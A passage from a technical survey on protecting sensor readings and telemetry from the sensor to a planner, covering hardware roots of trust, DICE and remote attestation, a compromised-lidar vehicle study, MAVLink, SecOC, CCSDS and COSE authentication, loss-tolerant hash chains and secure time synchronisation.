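A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip, like the one in a bank card, that signs data on request without releasing its key. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a similar component for computers that also stores hashes of the software the computer has loaded and can sign them. Ordinary software usually reads the sensor and passes the reading to the secure element or TPM, which signs whatever it receives. An intruder who controls that software can't steal the key but can use it to sign false readings.

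A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the main processor with its own memory. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world, and the hardware stops normal software from reading secure memory. The secure world can run programs, so it can hold the sensor's driver as well as the key. Readings are then protected from the moment the driver reads the sensor. *SMARM+* (2026) describes the variant for Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers. These are in an estimated 22 billion devices, though many older models lack TrustZone.

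A physical unclonable function derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. For instance, some memory cells tend to start up as 1 and others as 0, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The device regenerates its key from this pattern each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. This can give a small sensor its own key without a separate security chip. If the sensor also has circuits to sign or encrypt, it can protect each reading right after the converter produces it.

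### An identity that changes with the firmware

A receiver also needs to know which device holds a key. IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (802.1AR, 2018) provides for two kinds of identity. The manufacturer installs a globally unique identity and protects it from modification. A network administrator can then add local identities, which nobody can feasibly forge or move to another device without the private key. For the runway thermometer, the manufacturer's identity might contain a serial number, and the airport's might contain the station's name.

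These identities can stay the same whatever firmware the device runs. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) instead produces an identity that depends on the firmware. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry standards body, describes it as an option for designers who have no access to a TPM. The manufacturer gives each device a random secret *U*. Each time the device starts, DICE hashes the first piece of firmware, *F*, and calculates an identifier, for example as

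*I* = HMAC(*U*, Hash(*F*)),

where HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function. DICE then blocks access to *U* until the next reset and passes *I* to the firmware, which can derive signing keys from it.

If malware replaces the firmware, Hash(*F*) changes and the malware receives a different identifier. It can't calculate the old one without *U*. Opening the device's debug port doesn't reveal *U*, because the specification requires attempts to read it in debug mode to fail or return an unrelated value. A legitimate security patch also changes the identifier, so the manufacturer has to arrange for receivers to recognise the new one. Changes to DICE itself don't alter the identifier, so users of updatable versions have to trust the manufacturer's update process.

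Firmware usually starts in stages, and each stage can hash the next before running it. Android has adopted DICE and extends the calculation through these stages. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, this gives each piece of firmware a separate cryptographic identity. The chain starts from a root of trust, which everyone has to assume is correct because nothing earlier measures it. The measurements cover the code only as the device loaded it, so they don't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program.

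### Attester, verifier and relying party

These measurements are useful to a planner only if something outside the sensor compares them with the expected values. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces signed evidence about its hardware and software. The verifier assesses that evidence and issues a result, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In a car, the lidar could be the attester, a separate security module the verifier, and the planner the relying party.

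The verifier also needs reference values and an endorsement from the manufacturer or someone else it trusts. It compares the evidence with the reference values, which are typically hashes of approved firmware. The endorsement is a signed statement that the device can measure its software properly and protect its key. With a separate verifier, the planner doesn't have to recognise every approved firmware version of every sensor. A common format for reference values would make verification easier for a carmaker with many suppliers, but the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the proposed format as a draft in early 2026.

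Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which one lead attester collects evidence from the others and forwards it to an outside verifier with a description of the whole assembly. Their example is a large network router made of separate modules, but the arrangement would suit a car or ship equally well, since a vehicle with ten sensors wouldn't need a separate connection to the verifier for each one.

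Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice the relying party makes. A verifier might report that a lidar's firmware is genuine but two versions old. The planner or its designers still have to decide whether to drive on that lidar's data.

Like signed readings, attestation evidence can be out of date, because a device may answer a fresh nonce by signing measurements of its software that it took at startup, hours earlier. An adversary who obtains the evidence may also learn from it that the device is running firmware with a known weakness.

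### What each design still trusts

Saroiu and Wolman described two designs. One used a TPM and an isolated program that signs the readings, and the other built a TPM into the sensor. In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues included the sensor's configuration in the attestation along with the software that read it. This matters because correct software can produce wrong readings if the sensor is set to the wrong range or sampling rate. Their design also let an application lock a secret and recover it only when the sensor readings met a set condition.

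Later designs moved the driver and the signing key into TrustZone. The main operating system then no longer has to be trusted, but the developer still has to assign the sensor, its bus and its memory to the secure world correctly. Noori and Shepherd cite a case in which insecure default settings on some NXP processors let normal software bypass TrustZone's memory protection. In another case, on Qualcomm chips, one trusted program could read data from a sensor connection that a different trusted program had opened. Both are access control failures that even perfect cryptography would not have prevented.

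The table compares the main designs by where protection begins and what a receiver still has to trust.

| Design | Where protection of the reading begins | What the receiver still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| TPM with attested software | When the attested software handles the reading | The sensor, its wiring, the software that reads it and the layer that isolates that software |
| Signing inside TrustZone | When the secure driver reads the sensor | The sensor, its wiring, the driver and the TrustZone settings |
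| Key and signing circuit inside the sensor | At the sensor's output or just before it | The sensor's own hardware and firmware |
| SensorGuard-RV | In the hardware controller that reads the sensor | The sensor, its wiring, the setup firmware and the program that uses the reading |

Moving protection closer to the sensor means fewer components have to be trusted, but it makes the system less flexible. A driver in TrustZone can change the sampling rate or filter out noise before signing the readings, which a simple hardware circuit can't do.

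### SensorGuard-RV

Noori and Shepherd's SensorGuard-RV protects readings as they travel from the controller that collects them to a register inside the processor. Their prototype uses a small accelerometer and an open-source processor running on a reconfigurable chip, which lets researchers test new circuits without manufacturing them.

At startup, trusted firmware sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate, then transfers the sensor to a dedicated hardware controller. This transfer can't be undone until the next reset. Software can then request readings but can't send commands to the sensor. A gate also disconnects the ordinary receive line so that software can't read the raw value while the controller is encrypting it.

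For each request, the controller reads four bytes from the accelerometer and applies authenticated encryption, which hides the value and adds a tag that exposes any change. The resulting packet contains a sequence number, the encrypted reading and the tag:

4 + 4 + 16 = 24 bytes.

Ordinary software copies the packet through memory. It can lose or damage the packet, but because the key stays in hardware, it can't read the value, and any change it makes to the value can be detected.

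A new processor instruction then checks the tag and the sequence number, and writes the decrypted value to a register only if both checks succeed. If software decrypted the value first and checked afterwards, an intruder could replace the value in between. If a check fails, the instruction returns zero and a status code. The program has to read the status code because an accelerometer at rest can also measure zero.

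To reject replays, the processor accepts only sequence numbers higher than the last one it accepted. The hardware also draws a random 96-bit number *E* at each startup and combines it with the sequence number *s* to form the nonce for encryption:

*N* = *E* ∥ *s*,

where ∥ means that one number follows the other. After a restart *E* is different, so the checks reject a packet from before the restart even if its sequence number is high enough.

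A protected reading takes 51.9 microseconds, or 5,191 clock cycles. Reading the accelerometer takes 4,901 of those cycles, and the two cryptographic circuits take 30. The system completed 19,015 protected readings a second, about 5% more than the same processor running ordinary software without encryption. This comparison doesn't show that encryption saves time, because the system also replaced a slow software routine with a dedicated controller, and the experiment didn't test that controller without encryption.

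The increases in power and hardware were larger. Estimated power rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, and the design needed about two and a half times as much logic. The extra 250 milliwatts adds up to 6 watt-hours a day, which is negligible for a car but significant for a battery-powered weather station. The power estimates came from design software, and a purpose-built chip might well use less. Noori and Shepherd also describe a less resource-intensive alternative for this kind of processor that needs no cryptography, in which memory protection reserves the sensor for one trusted driver. This requires trusting the driver again and depends on correct settings for every region of memory the reading passes through.

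The design would need changes before it could protect a lidar. Its 19,015 four-byte readings a second amount to about 76 kilobytes, whereas a lidar that produces a million eight-byte points a second generates 8 megabytes. Larger packets would reduce the overhead, since the same 20 bytes of sequence number and tag would add less than 2% to a 1,200-byte packet, but Noori and Shepherd's circuits handle only four-byte readings.

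Of the five properties, SensorGuard-RV protects integrity best. It also establishes origin within one device, but the packet doesn't name the sensor, so a system with several sensors would have to add that information. It protects freshness only partly, because an intruder can't replay an old packet but can hold back a new one and deliver it late. Gaps in the sequence numbers can reveal missing packets, but the numbers count requests, not new measurements. The prototype's accelerometer updates 100 times a second, so a program that requests readings more often receives the same measurement under several numbers.

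Noori and Shepherd exclude manipulation of the measured quantity, physical attacks on the sensor or circuit board, and extraction of the key. Protection also ends at the register. If the planner runs on another computer, software has to send the value on under a different key, and an intruder who controls that software can change the value before sending it.

### Malicious code inside a lidar

All these designs depend on the sensor being trustworthy. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested what happens when it isn't. They put malicious code inside a lidar to add points to its output or remove them. Engineers from the manufacturer, Ouster, helped them modify the firmware in a closed test environment. The study therefore shows the effects of a compromised lidar but doesn't reveal a flaw in the lidars Ouster sells.

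The team mounted the lidar on an autonomous tactical vehicle that ran its normal production software. When the lidar stopped sending points, the vehicle made an emergency stop, as it would after an ordinary fault. When the lidar reported obstacles that didn't exist, the vehicle took evasive action and eventually aborted its mission. When the lidar left out a real obstacle, the vehicle drove into it.

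The vehicle's cameras were working correctly throughout, and the software combined their data with the lidar's, but Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that it relied mainly on the lidar for the position and shape of obstacles. They tested one type of vehicle and didn't measure how well any defence would have worked. They haven't released the video of the vehicle trials because of an agreement with a partner, so outsiders can't easily check the details. Even so, the collision is good evidence that a planner can handle the loss of a sensor safely and still fail when the sensor sends plausible false data.

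A signature on the lidar's output wouldn't have prevented the collision. The lidar would have signed the false point cloud with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. Pulse fingerprinting wouldn't have helped either, because it checks only the incoming light.

Manufacturers usually protect against altered firmware by signing each release, and the device refuses to run anything without a valid signature. Hallyburton and Pajic find that this protection is often incomplete for sensors. A vehicle's main computer typically checks its software at startup, but the attached sensors may not check theirs. Signing also usually covers only the main program, not the calibration tables and settings that technicians can change in the field, which affect the output too. Even a complete check can't detect malicious code that a supplier added before the manufacturer signed the release, because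 the firmware did come from the manufacturer.

### Attestation while the sensor is running

Hallyburton and Pajic recommend stronger protection of sensor firmware first, and then runtime attestation, in which the sensor repeatedly proves to another component that it is still running approved code. Attestation would expose a sensor running an unapproved program. It could also expose altered calibration tables if it covers them, but the verifier would then need separate reference values for each sensor, since calibration differs between units.

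Runtime attestation can't expose malicious code that was already in the approved firmware, because the manufacturer would have calculated the reference value from that firmware and the sensor's measurement would match it. Hallyburton and Pajic also warn that attestation could add delay and create new points of failure, and note that it isn't yet standard for sensors.

Work on a vehicle's electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as braking and steering, gives some idea of the delay. These units typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is usually too short to check a signature over all their firmware. Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, instead check randomly chosen blocks while the vehicle is running. If a share *f* of the blocks has changed and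 a unit checks *n* random blocks, the chance of missing the change is about

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Spot checks save time at each check but may take several rounds to find a small change. For example, with 1% of the blocks altered, a check of 100 blocks misses the change about 37% of the time, but five such checks all miss it only about 0.7% of the time. On Dafoe and colleagues' prototype, producing a proof for 200 kilobytes of firmware took about 40 milliseconds and verifying it took about 32. The method checks permanent storage for malware, so it can miss code that exists only in working memory.

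Dafoe and colleagues also address what to do after a failed check. Their prototype restored the previous firmware in 1.3 seconds, but the malicious code keeps running in memory until the unit restarts. Restarting a brake controller while the car is moving could cause a crash, so the unit reports the failure and the vehicle's main controller chooses a safe moment to restart it. Restarting a lidar on a motorway would pose a similar problem, because the planner would lose data it needs.

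A successful check also loses value as it ages. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside unit to change a traffic light. The roadside unit has to show that its own software is sound before it can grant the request. They simulated the vehicle but used a real TPM and network. Under their rule, the decision must arrive before the vehicle does, and the evidence must be no older than the vehicle's travel time to the junction. If the evidence is already *a* seconds old when the vehicle asks, and the decision takes *L* seconds, a vehicle at speed *v* has to ask from a distance of at least

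*d* = *v*(*a* + *L*).

They set the decision delay, *L*, at 0.56 seconds, which covered 95% of their measurements. At 110 km/h, the minimum distance is 17 metres with new evidence, 78 metres if the evidence is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old. The system normally refreshed its evidence every 2 seconds and tolerated gaps of up to 10. Evidence age therefore affected the distance more than the decision delay did, and operators can reduce it by changing a setting. The age limit was a policy choice, and a looser limit would allow shorter distances.

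Nikou and colleagues' system can also report whether it refused a request because the software failed its check, the evidence was too old or the decision came too late. A planner could use the same distinction for its sensors, since it should recheck a sensor whose last result is old but has reason to stop using one that failed.

The prototype ran the verifier and the decision software on the roadside unit itself, so an intruder who controlled the unit could suppress or ignore a failed check. A sensor maker could easily repeat this mistake. The TPM protects the evidence from forgery but can't make the software act on it, so the component that checks a lidar's evidence should be outside the lidar.

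### Extracted keys and revocation

Much of the research on signed readings assumes that nobody will extract a sensor's key. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which biometric sensors sign a confirmation that they have recognised someone. The paper formally verifies the protocol's main security properties, but the proof assumes that secure hardware works as specified and that an intruder is unlikely to clone a sensor's key undetected. That may be reasonable for a good secure element in a locked building, but the assumption is weaker for a cheap sensor on a public road, where an adversary can remove the device and work on it elsewhere. *SMARM+* cites studies of TrustZone devices in which poor key storage led to practical attacks despite the hardware protection.

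The damage from an extracted key depends largely on how many devices share it. The key in the SensorGuard-RV prototype is part of the chip's configuration, and Noori and Shepherd say a real product would need a separate key for each device. Dafoe and colleagues' control units share a key with every other unit in the same zone of the vehicle, so someone who extracted it from one unit could presumably forge reports that the others are healthy.

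If each sensor has its own key, an operator can revoke a stolen key and keep the other sensors in service. Receivers stop accepting the key once they learn that the issuer has published the revocation, so a ship without a data connection may go on accepting it for days. Certificates that expire quickly shorten this period, but a genuine sensor that can't renew its certificate in time becomes unusable. Revocation also raises doubts about older readings, because a thief can put an earlier date on a new forgery. An independent time stamp from before the theft would show that a reading already existed then.

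DICE makes some leaks easier to repair. If a firmware flaw exposes the identifier *I*, the patched firmware receives a new identifier and verifiers can reject the old one. But if the device secret *U* leaks, a patch doesn't help, because anyone who has *U* can calculate the identifier for any firmware, including future versions. The owner may then have to replace the device.

A verifier can also reduce its risk by accepting only listed devices. Birkholz and colleagues note that this is narrower than accepting every device a manufacturer endorses, and that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible. If an airport lists the keys of its own weather stations, it isn't affected when someone buys the same model and extracts that unit's key.

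### Suppliers and product-security rules

Cryptography can help a buyer check what a supplier delivered, but it can't show whether the supplier is honest. The Trusted Computing Group defines platform certificates, which record a device's components and roots of trust. It also defines signed manifests, which list the measurements that approved firmware should produce. A carmaker could use the certificate to detect a substituted part and the manifest to detect altered firmware. To guard against malicious code in the approved firmware, Hallyburton and Pajic recommend supplier vetting, independent firmware audits and buying from more than one source. These measures take time and money, and an audit requires access to code that lidar makers usually keep secret.

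Product-security law is beginning to require some basic protection. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including many sensors. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and meet most of the act's other requirements from December 2027. They will have to protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, keep a list of software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The act lets manufacturers choose the technique, so it doesn't specifically require signed readings or attestation. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but secure elements and tamper-resistant chips face stricter procedures.

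The act also excludes many products that EU rules for road vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment already cover. For cars, the main cybersecurity rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which requires the carmaker to manage risks across the vehicle, including those from suppliers. A lidar maker therefore tends to meet these requirements through its contract with the carmaker. Hallyburton and Pajic write that the automotive standards ISO/SAE 21434 and UL 4600 rely heavily on suppliers certifying their own work, and that a lidar gets little independent review once it is part of a vehicle.

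## Telemetry and IoT streams between the sensor and the planner

After a reading leaves the sensor, it usually passes through several machines, often run by different organisations. Engineers can protect the connections between those machines, the reading itself, or both.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data only while it travels between the two ends of a connection. The two ends agree on temporary keys, and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Someone on the network between them can't read the data, change it unnoticed or replay it within that connection. But the receiving machine decrypts the data and can alter it before sending it on.

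### One reading and four connections

Suppose the runway thermometer measures −1.8°C at six in the morning. The station sends the reading to a gateway, which forwards it to a message broker, a server that distributes messages to subscribing programs. A cloud database subscribes and stores the reading, and the de-icing agent fetches it from there. TLS protects all four connections.

An intruder who controls the broker changes −1.8 to +1.8. The broker then sends the false value to the database over a properly protected connection, and the agent decides no crews are needed. If the station had signed the reading together with its name, the time and a sequence number, the agent could have checked the signature and rejected the altered value.

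| Event | TLS on every connection | Signature made by the station |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network alters the reading | The next machine detects it | The agent detects it |
| The gateway, broker or database alters it | Nobody detects it | The agent detects it |
| The broker delivers an old reading | Nobody detects it | The agent detects it if it checks the signed time |
| A machine on the way drops the reading | Nobody detects it | The next numbered reading reveals the gap |
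| An outsider tries to read it | TLS prevents this | The signature doesn't prevent this |

Old readings are a common problem even without an adversary. Many brokers keep the latest message on each topic and send it to every new subscriber, so a program that subscribes at nine o'clock can receive a temperature reading from six.

Most systems should use both signatures and TLS, because TLS encrypts the readings, which a signature doesn't, and lets the station check that it has reached the right gateway. With signatures, though, the gateway can't simply convert or average readings, and the database has to keep the exact bytes that the station signed. Storing −1.8 as −1.80 would invalidate the signature, even though the temperature is the same.

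### A drone on a 5G network

Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested the same difference on an emulated 5G network. A simulated drone and its ground station communicated using MAVLink, the message format used by the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. 5G's radio protection ends at the base station, and the team assumed an adversary controlled a base station the network still trusted. The drone followed altered navigation commands while the ground station's session looked normal.

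Encrypting the network beyond the base station with IPsec did not prevent the tampering, because the base station had already altered the commands. When the team switched on MAVLink's own message signing, the drone rejected the altered commands. The experiment tested commands, but telemetry passes through the same base stations in the other direction.

In another of the team's experiments, competing traffic on a commercial Nokia network core delayed and dropped messages without altering them. Between 6% and 16% of commands never arrived. In one test, a typical round trip took 25 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 600. The devices remained connected throughout, so a planner can't take a working connection as a sign that its telemetry is recent. The tests used scripts in place of a drone, so they don't show how a real autopilot would have flown.

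### Drones: MAVLink 2 signing

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* adds 13 bytes to a message: a link number, a 48-bit timestamp and a 48-bit tag. The sender computes

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(*k* ∥ message ∥ link number ∥ timestamp),

where *k* is a 32-byte secret key that both ends share and ∥ joins the parts together. Despite the name "signing", this is a message authentication code, so either end could have produced a given tag. A random guess succeeds about once in 281 trillion attempts.

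The timestamp counts 10-microsecond units since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. A receiver rejects a message if it is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

MAVLink message signing is optional, and PX4 leaves it off by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Even with signing switched on, PX4 accepts every message until someone installs a key. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1579* (March 2026) lists the lack of required authentication as a critical weakness, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes typical MAVLink systems as running on implicit trust.

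Replay protection also depends on how people use the drone. PX4 saves its timestamp during a proper shutdown, but most owners just pull out the battery. The saved timestamp then usually dates from the day they installed the key, which makes it a poor starting point for rejecting old messages.

MAVLink recommends removing the tags before storing telemetry in a log, so that an attacker can't collect large numbers of them. This protects the key but leaves the log without evidence of origin, so anyone who later trains a model on the log has to trust whoever stored it.

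### Cars: SecOC

Inside a car, a classic CAN bus message carries only eight bytes of data. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, therefore lets designers shorten both the tag and the freshness counter. Its profile for CAN sends 28 bits of the tag and the lowest 4 bits of a 64-bit counter, which together fill half of the eight bytes.

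The receiver works out the other 60 bits of the counter from its own copy. The four transmitted bits are enough if it has missed no more than 15 messages. After a longer gap, it may reconstruct the wrong counter value and reject genuine messages until the two ends resynchronise. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a different profile to speed up resynchronisation.

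Two other AUTOSAR profiles use 24-bit tags, so a random guess has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. One of them has no freshness value, so it can't detect replays. AUTOSAR notes that NIST generally considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing and leaves shorter tags to expert judgement. The specification also provides an override that lets through messages that fail the check. A planner therefore can't assume that messages from a SecOC-protected bus have passed unless the bus software reports the result with the data.

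### Spacecraft: space data link security

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members are space agencies, chose much longer tags. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains why. A cash machine can lock itself after a few failed attempts, but a satellite that did so might shut out its own operators. CCSDS therefore assumes that an adversary can keep guessing at 64 commands a second for 48 hours:

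64 × 48 × 3,600 = 11,059,200 guesses.

The chance that at least one of these guesses succeeds would be about 48% against a 24-bit tag and about 3 in 10³² against the recommended 128-bit tag. A short tag can still be reasonable in a car if something limits the number of guesses.

For freshness, commands carry a 32-bit sequence number, and telemetry uses a 96-bit counter that the encryption already needs. The receiver accepts numbers within a window, so it can still accept later frames after a few are lost.

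The protection runs from the spacecraft to mission control. The ground station in between can read the frame headers to route the data but needs no key, unlike the 5G base station, which had to decrypt the traffic. If mission control passes the telemetry on to a planner elsewhere, it has to protect that transfer separately.

Each mission decides whether to use authentication, encryption, both or neither. CCSDS warns that encryption alone doesn't prevent someone from substituting data. *On Requirements & Concepts for TT&C Link Key Management* (Bader, 2024) reports that many operational satellites have no cryptographic protection on their control links. The CCSDS standard dates only from 2015, and satellites take years to build, with many then operating for more than a decade. *scsp URI and SCSP*, a proposal from September 2026, says that established defence and agency missions use the standard,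 while many older, commercial and small satellites send unauthenticated frames.

Bader, who works at Airbus, also finds that the accompanying key-management procedures can't restore security after an attacker has obtained all the keys. This matters for a satellite that has to keep its keys secret for 20 years.

### Small devices: COSE and entity attestation tokens

COSE is an internet standard for signing and encrypting data in a compact binary format suited to small devices. It defines how to package a signature or a message authentication code, but leaves the designer to choose the algorithm and ensure that messages are fresh. A common signature takes 64 bytes, and the shortest standard authentication codes take 8.

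An entity attestation token, usually packaged with COSE, is a set of signed statements about a device, such as its identity and firmware. It can include a nonce from the receiver. A valid token doesn't show that a particular reading came from the device unless the same signature covers both the statements and the reading, or the token identifies the key that signed the reading.

The EU's digital COVID certificates used COSE signatures, so the format has worked on a very large scale. It is much less clear how many sensors use it for ordinary readings.

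| Scheme | Tag length | Freshness | Required? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVLink 2 signing | 48 bits | Increasing timestamp, one-minute limit | No, off by default in PX4 | Apparently uncommon |
| SecOC | 24 or 28 bits in the standard profiles | Counter or timestamp, absent in one profile | Designer's choice | No figures in the specification |
| CCSDS link security | 128 bits in the baseline | Sequence number or counter, with a window | Mission's choice | Agency and defence missions, missing from many satellites |
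| COSE | Often 512 bits for a signature, from 64 for a MAC | Designer must add it | Designer's choice | Wide outside sensing |
| Entity attestation token | As for COSE | Nonce | Designer's choice | Unclear for sensors |

### The cost on slow links

These tags add proportionally more to small messages. *Unified Message Model for Heterogeneous Serial Data Exchange Protocols* (2026) describes a standard MAVLink message that reports a drone's orientation in 40 bytes. Signing increases the message to 53 bytes, about a third more. Drone telemetry radios can be as slow as 19.2 kilobits per second. At that rate, ignoring the radio's own overhead, a link could carry 60 unsigned messages a second but only 45 signed ones.

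Sonaglio and colleagues measured delay rather than capacity, and found that commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without signing, in three five-minute runs of each. Their software ran on an ordinary computer over a fast emulated network, so the results show that signing needn't slow down a 5G drone link, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on a small processor or a slow radio.

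Savchenko (2026), in *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry*, calculated the overhead of protecting a spacecraft's emergency messages. A protected message has 448 bits, including 128 for the authentication tag and 96 for the time and a counter. The standard message has 250 bits, so Savchenko puts the increase at 79%. The real increase may be larger, because the standard message includes 48 bits for error correction, which the new format leaves to another part of the radio system. On a link of 9.6 kilobits per second, transmission time rises from 26 to 47 milliseconds. At one message a second, that still uses less than 5% of the link.

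### Aircraft and ships that broadcast without authentication

ADS-B for aircraft and AIS for ships have no authentication. Anyone nearby can receive a vehicle's position without prior arrangement, which makes both systems useful for avoiding collisions.

Many false tracks, including those in the Black Sea, result from spoofed satellite navigation. Signing the broadcasts wouldn't expose them, because the aircraft or ship would be signing its own false position.

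Other false tracks originate outside the vehicle. In June 2021, AIS tracking services showed a British destroyer, HMS *Defender*, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. A signature could have helped, because whoever invented the messages wouldn't have had the ships' keys.

Researchers have proposed both digital signatures and TESLA, the delayed-key method that OSNMA uses. Bandwidth is an obstacle to signatures. Only 56 of the 112 bits in an ADS-B message carry content, so a 512-bit signature would need ten extra messages on a busy frequency. TESLA needs much less space, but the receiver has to wait for the key and know the time.

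Replacing the equipment already on aircraft and ships would take many years, and older receivers would have to understand the new messages in the meantime. Key management is also a political problem. A secret key shared by every aircraft would soon leak, while separate public keys would require an international system, trusted by all participating states, for issuing and revoking certificates.

During such a long transition, a planner couldn't simply ignore unsigned traffic reports. A false report might make the drone turn away unnecessarily, but ignoring a true one could cause a collision. PX4 already accepts unsigned ADS-B reports and collision warnings, even in its strictest signing mode, because the systems that send them may not support signing.

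### What remains verifiable after packet loss

Telemetry links often lose data, so a receiver has to determine what is missing and whether it can still check the rest. MAVLink numbers its messages from 0 to 255 and then starts again. At 50 messages a second, the numbers repeat about every five seconds, and losing exactly 256 messages in a row leaves no gap in the numbering. A jump in the signed timestamp doesn't prove that messages were lost, because the sender may have sent nothing during that time.

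A longer signed counter on every reading would solve this, but signing every reading may demand too much of a small sensor. A less demanding method is to include the hash of each reading in the next one and sign only occasionally. Each signed reading, called a checkpoint, authenticates all the earlier readings that the hashes link to it. If a reading goes missing, the next one still contains its hash, which is evidence that the missing reading existed.

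A simple chain copes badly with loss, because one missing reading cuts off everything between it and the previous checkpoint. If 1% of readings go missing at random and every hundredth is a checkpoint, the average share of received readings that the receiver can verify is

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹)/100 ≈ 63%.

*Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) adds another hash to each reading, taken from the reading *a* places earlier, so the chain survives up to *a* − 1 consecutive losses. Suppose *a* = 3, reading 1100 is a checkpoint, and readings 1098 and 1099 are missing. Reading 1100 contains the hash of 1097, so the receiver can continue verifying from there. If 1097 is missing too, no later reading connects to anything before the gap, and the receiver can't verify readings 1001 to 1096 even if they arrived intact.

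Saito simulated 10,000 readings with losses of up to 50%. The extra hash greatly increased the share that remained verifiable, but raising *a* beyond about 10 helped little. The simulation removed readings independently at random, whereas real losses often come in bursts. A sensor that reports once a second and loses its connection for 30 seconds in a tunnel would need *a* to be at least 31. Saito suggests adjusting *a* as conditions change.

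Checkpoints also delay verification. With one reading a second and a checkpoint every 100 readings, the receiver may wait 99 seconds before it can verify a reading. That is fine for checking whether a vaccine shipment stayed cold but far too slow for a car. Signing every reading removes the wait, and the hashes are then needed only to reveal gaps.

Saito's sensors also send evidence from each checkpoint to a separate service, which combines many hashes into one and writes that to the Ethereum blockchain. Neither the sensor's operator nor the company relaying the data can later change the record, so it can serve as an independent time stamp if someone later steals the sensor's key. Missing evidence is also a sign that something went wrong.

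The blockchain doesn't store the readings, so it can't restore lost ones. It also can't show that a reading was true, because a compromised sensor can submit the hash of a false value. Saito therefore assumes that the sensor is tamper-evident and suggests using a physical unclonable function for its key. Any record-keeper independent of both the operator and the relaying company could provide much the same evidence of time. The blockchain's advantage is that users don't have to rely on a single organisation to keep the record, although Saito assumes that the blockchain resists tampering.

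### Getting the time from a network

Every freshness check that uses a timestamp depends on the receiver's clock. Many devices set theirs with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The device sends a request at *t*₁ by its own clock, the server receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₄. The device estimates its clock error as

*θ* = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄))/2.

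Ordinary NTP doesn't authenticate the server's replies, but Network Time Security (NTS) does. The device first opens a TLS connection to obtain keys, and then each time message carries an authentication code. The device puts a random number in its request and the reply has to repeat it, so an old reply fails the check. The server doesn't need to store keys for millions of clients, because each device returns an encrypted copy of its keys with every request.

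NTS can't prevent someone from delaying a genuine message. The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long, so an extra delay of *δ* in one direction shifts the estimate by *δ*/2. The error from delays can't exceed half the round-trip time, so a device that rejects round trips longer than 200 milliseconds limits this error to 100 milliseconds. That is well within MAVLink's one-minute limit and the 15 seconds that OSNMA allows.

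A device that starts up without a working clock can't check whether a TLS certificate has expired. A battery-powered clock solves this. Without one, a device that saved the time before shutting down can at least rule out earlier dates.

Lidars and cameras in a vehicle often need clocks that agree to within a microsecond, so engineers synchronize them with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). Network switches measure how long they hold each PTP message and write a correction into it. That change would invalidate an authentication code over the whole message, so, as with gateways, either the switches also need the key or the correction has to stay outside the protection. PTP's optional authentication also doesn't stop delays, and a delay of a few microseconds is too much at this precision.

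A wrong clock can also make a receiver reject good data. When Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock back by several years, the drone rejected the station's properly signed commands. Savchenko's receiver accepts messages only within a two-second window, which is normally wide enough because a good spacecraft clock drifts by about 130 milliseconds in half a day. But spoofed satellite navigation could set the clock wrong and cause the receiver to reject genuine telemetry.

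MAVLink has a similar dependence, because a drone without its own clock takes the time from GPS. Savchenko includes a counter as well as a timestamp, so ground control can keep rejecting replays by number while operators correct the clock. Until the clock is corrected, ground control can tell which of two messages the spacecraft sent first but not how old either one is.

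## Chain of custody for satellite images and recorded sensor data

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of who held or changed data between capture and use. Telemetry messages should reach the planner exactly as the sensor sent them, but satellite images normally pass through several organisations for processing first, because the raw data is of little use without it. The chain of custody for an image therefore has to distinguish honest processing from tampering, even though both change the pixels.

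### Why the satellite's signature stops matching

A hypothetical software agent plans routes for relief trucks after a flood. It buys satellite images from a reseller and checks them for roads under water. In this example, the satellite signs each image before sending it to the ground.

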